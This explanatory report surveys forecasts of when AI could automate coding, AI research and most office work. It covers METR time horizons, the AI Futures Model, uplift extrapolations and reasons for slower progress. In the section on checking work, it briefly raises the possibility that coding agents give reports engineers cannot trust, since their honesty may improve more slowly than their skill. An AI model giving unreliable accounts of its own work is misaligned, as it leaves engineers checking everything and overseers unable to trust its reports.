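Horizon estimates also depend on which index is used. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software index, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Switching to the software index therefore shifts the gap between the two models by five points. At the rate in the Mythos calculation, about four points per doubling, this changes the ratio between their estimated horizons by a factor of about 2.4.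 METR's tasks are mostly software, so the software index is the more natural choice, but many published estimates use the general one.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is another estimate from the ECI, and it fits poorly with the reported work week. METR's 50% horizons have been four to ten times as long as its 80% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% implies 107 to 267 hours at 50%, compared with about 40 reported. Part of the 133-fold gap Naam finds between the best models' test horizons and OpenAI's internal work may therefore come from the conversion of ECI scores to hours. If the 40 hours are instead an 80% horizon, the conversion gave a slightly low estimate, and all the 50% dates calculated above are too late.

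## Forecasts of full automation and the case for slower growth

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows its development. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A more conservative model by METR's Thomas Kwa predicts near-complete automation of AI research in late 2032.

"Full automation" can mean automating coding at a leading AI company, all of that company's research, or most office work everywhere. AI will probably master these in that order, and the dates could be far apart.

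### From task length to whole jobs

A time horizon covers single test tasks. To predict when agents could do a whole job, forecasters must decide how long a horizon the job requires and how reliable the agent must be. They must also allow for the messiness of real work and for AI speeding up its own development.

The required horizon is the hardest of these to choose. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. Estimates of the allowance for messy work vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, while Naam's ratio for OpenAI was 33.

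The table shows how much each choice moves the date if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 10 times longer | 12 months later |
| Reliability | 99% instead of 80% | 16 to 28 months later, depending on the curve |
| Messy work | Horizon 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 months later |
| Messy work | Horizon 33 times shorter | 18 months later |
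| Faster AI research | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 4 months earlier for a work year |

*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post about METR's January revision, projects that models will have time horizons of about six months in early 2028 if progress continues at its early-2026 pace. It says this would probably be enough to make AI companies' research about twice as fast, and it forecasts broadly human-level AI in 2028 or 2029.

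One step of that forecast is already out of date. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up progress there by nearly the forecast amount in October 2026, when the reported time horizon was only about a work week.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model simulates a leading AI company whose models help to build their successors.

1. It combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the software into one number, "effective compute", which stands for how capable the company's AI is.
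2. From that number, it estimates how much of the coding AI can do, and adds human and AI work together to get the total coding labour.
3. Coding labour and the chips available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. "Research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them well, determines how much the company learns from each one. One author, Eli Lifland, estimates that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times that of the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.
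5. What the company learns makes its software more efficient. Since August, the model has also required a new training run before an improvement takes effect, which makes very fast take-offs less likely.
6. Effective compute rises, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 is the most speculative once AI is better than people. In an earlier version, research taste three standard deviations above the median made research 3.7 times as productive. Taste nine standard deviations above the median would then make research about 50 times as productive, but no such researcher has ever existed, so nobody can check whether ideas that good exist.

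### Full automation of coding

The first milestone in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model put this milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model had. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

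Because of the problems with time horizons, the group now also dates the milestone by AI companies' revenue and by "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It gives uplift the most weight. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

Time needed = d × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Here *d* is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. In August, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. The next table shows the resulting date and how it shifts when one input changes.

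| Inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The forecast depends most on the current uplift, with the highest and lowest values giving dates two and a half years apart. The value of 4 is the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April. The value of 1.04 comes from METR's second trial with developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound because of which developers stayed out of the trial.

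Both sources are weak. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the group admits that it may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views.

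Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

An AI could write all of a company's code and still fall short of an Automated Coder, which would be worth giving up every engineer to keep. OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of their team to keep today's agents. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies and teams, and they still need engineers.

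### Full automation of AI research

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It has to do all the coding and decide what to try next.

In August, even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the forecasters, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably come in 2027.

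| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

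The earliest date is also the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues ran the full model many times with different inputs and kept the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the runs reached that speed-up. A result this unlikely may mean that AI is on one of the model's fastest paths, or that the model is wrong, in which case its fastest runs are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues are looking into what it got wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

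The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's range for the increase in overall progress is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.1 times. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the AI Futures Project itself sees much less public evidence for the 1.7 than for the rise in test scores.

#### How much of the research AI already does

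Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up for researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes chips as well as people, so Cotra squares that figure and gets four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

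In July, Kwa had started from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers write and reached a central estimate of only 2.5 times. The difference determines how much is left to automate.

Kwa's simpler forecasting model, which METR published in February 2026, shows why. It has far fewer inputs than the AI Futures Model and is deliberately cautious. It leaves out superhuman research taste, and AI never does quite all of the work. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so research labour becomes:

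Effective labour = L / (1 − f)

- **L** is the amount of human research labour.
- **f** is the share of research tasks that AI does. It rises along an S-curve as AI becomes more capable.

Labour doubles when AI does half of the tasks and grows a hundredfold when it does 99% of them. The model's median date for 99% is late 2032. That date depends heavily on how quickly *f*, the share of tasks AI does, rises with capability, which nobody had measured well in February.

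By this formula, a 2.5-fold speed-up means that AI does 60% of the tasks, and a tenfold speed-up means 90%. Reaching 99% requires another tenfold gain from 90%, compared with a 40-fold gain from 60%. If Cotra is right, Kwa's date is probably several years too late.

Anthropic's figures also suggest an early date. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. A straight line through those two shares reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve passes 90% around February 2027. Todd's date is reasonable, but six months of data can't show which curve is right.

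A person also still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads". Narayanan notes that the highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Claude could lead every task at Anthropic without being able to replace the researchers who approve its work.

#### Company goals

By its own measure, OpenAI met its goal of building a research "intern" on time, but an automated researcher would have to do much of the planning that OpenAI's staff still do.

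Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to test and considers it unlikely to come true. Evidence from November 2026 supports that view. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and Claude Fable 5.2 did not meet Epoch's standard for its own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious, saying that AI that designs its own successor is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

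Companies may also choose not to automate research fully even when they can. Narayanan quotes a September statement in which OpenAI says it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can do so safely. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast dates that companies go as fast as the technology allows, but it wants them to slow down or pause.

#### Older expert forecasts

Expert forecasts made before 2026 tend to give later dates. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that fully automating AI research before then would mostly require a breakthrough. The first judgement may still prove right, since the faster trend doesn't reach month-long tasks at that reliability until spring 2028. The case that a breakthrough is needed is weaker now. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt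 had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In another survey from August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about progress becoming more than three times as fast. That speed-up was hypothetical and seemed distant at the time, but it is now just above the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

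A much larger survey from 2023 shows how much a question's wording affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task, and the combined answer was 2047. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey is also too old to be much evidence about agents.

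### Why AI research could take longer

#### Scarce chips

A shortage of chips could hold back research even if AI labour were almost free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This weakens the argument for the near future, but a bottleneck could still appear at ten or a hundred times today's research labour.

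Other inputs may grow more slowly as well. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost everything) would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which would push those dates back further, not counting any help from AI. By July, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

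#### Work that nobody can check quickly

The acceleration METR measured was mostly in tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it may not carry over to more complex work. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, but those tasks also had checkable answers.

The strongest remaining reason to expect a later date is that a Superhuman AI Researcher has to make good decisions when the results may take months to appear. But this barrier isn't permanent. Models have become better at designing tests of AI ability, although METR hasn't yet found any of their designs useful. Companies can also test some research ideas by training small models, which makes part of the judgement checkable.

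Halstead raises the related possibility that the uplift from coding agents will grow more slowly if their honesty and reliability improve less quickly than their technical skill. Engineers who can't trust an agent's report have to check the work themselves, however fast the agent finishes it.

#### The work between tasks

Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI falls far short of automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily bring faster progress. AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to describe as a task. People still have to do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to define, so they remain a bottleneck.

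Evidence from software engineering supports this so far. Narayanan says that teams whose code comes almost entirely from AI release software moderately faster but have problems with code quality and burnout, and that the benefits for users are unclear.

Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. METR's assessment is evidence against the paradox at Anthropic, because the index it used measures the finished models rather than how busy the researchers are. If the company were running out of different ideas, that would probably take longer to show.

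### Most office work

Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They call this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They reason that automated research would quickly produce much more capable models. The forecast therefore depends on the research milestone arriving in 2027 and on very rapid progress in the following months.

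*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* instead extrapolates from the steady improvement in workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own jobs. It projects that by 2029 models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable quality, with an average success rate of 80–95%. Higher quality or near-perfect reliability would take several more years. If the odds of success on three- to four-hour tasks keep growing as fast as they did from 2024 to late 2025, the success rate will reach 99% around 2033.

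Progress has been much faster on the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent's odds of completing a freelance project acceptably grew sevenfold in about nine months. At that rate, agents would complete 90% of the projects by about the end of 2027. Some of the increase came from improvements to the test set-up, and developers can't repeat those gains indefinitely. Even so, the result weakens the idea that progress on all office work is as gradual as the rising-tide data suggest.

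Both projections are about what AI can do, but companies may take much longer to use it. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Similarly, an insurance company that gives AI agents to its staff still has to decide who is responsible for a wrong decision and how to check thousands of decisions.

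The evidence on adoption from 2026 is mixed. People have taken up AI quickly, and so has Anthropic in its own research, but adoption is unusually easy for an AI company. Its staff understand the agents, much of their work is already code, and they need few outside approvals to change how they work. Most employers have none of these advantages, so slow adoption is a much stronger reason to expect late automation of office work than of AI research.
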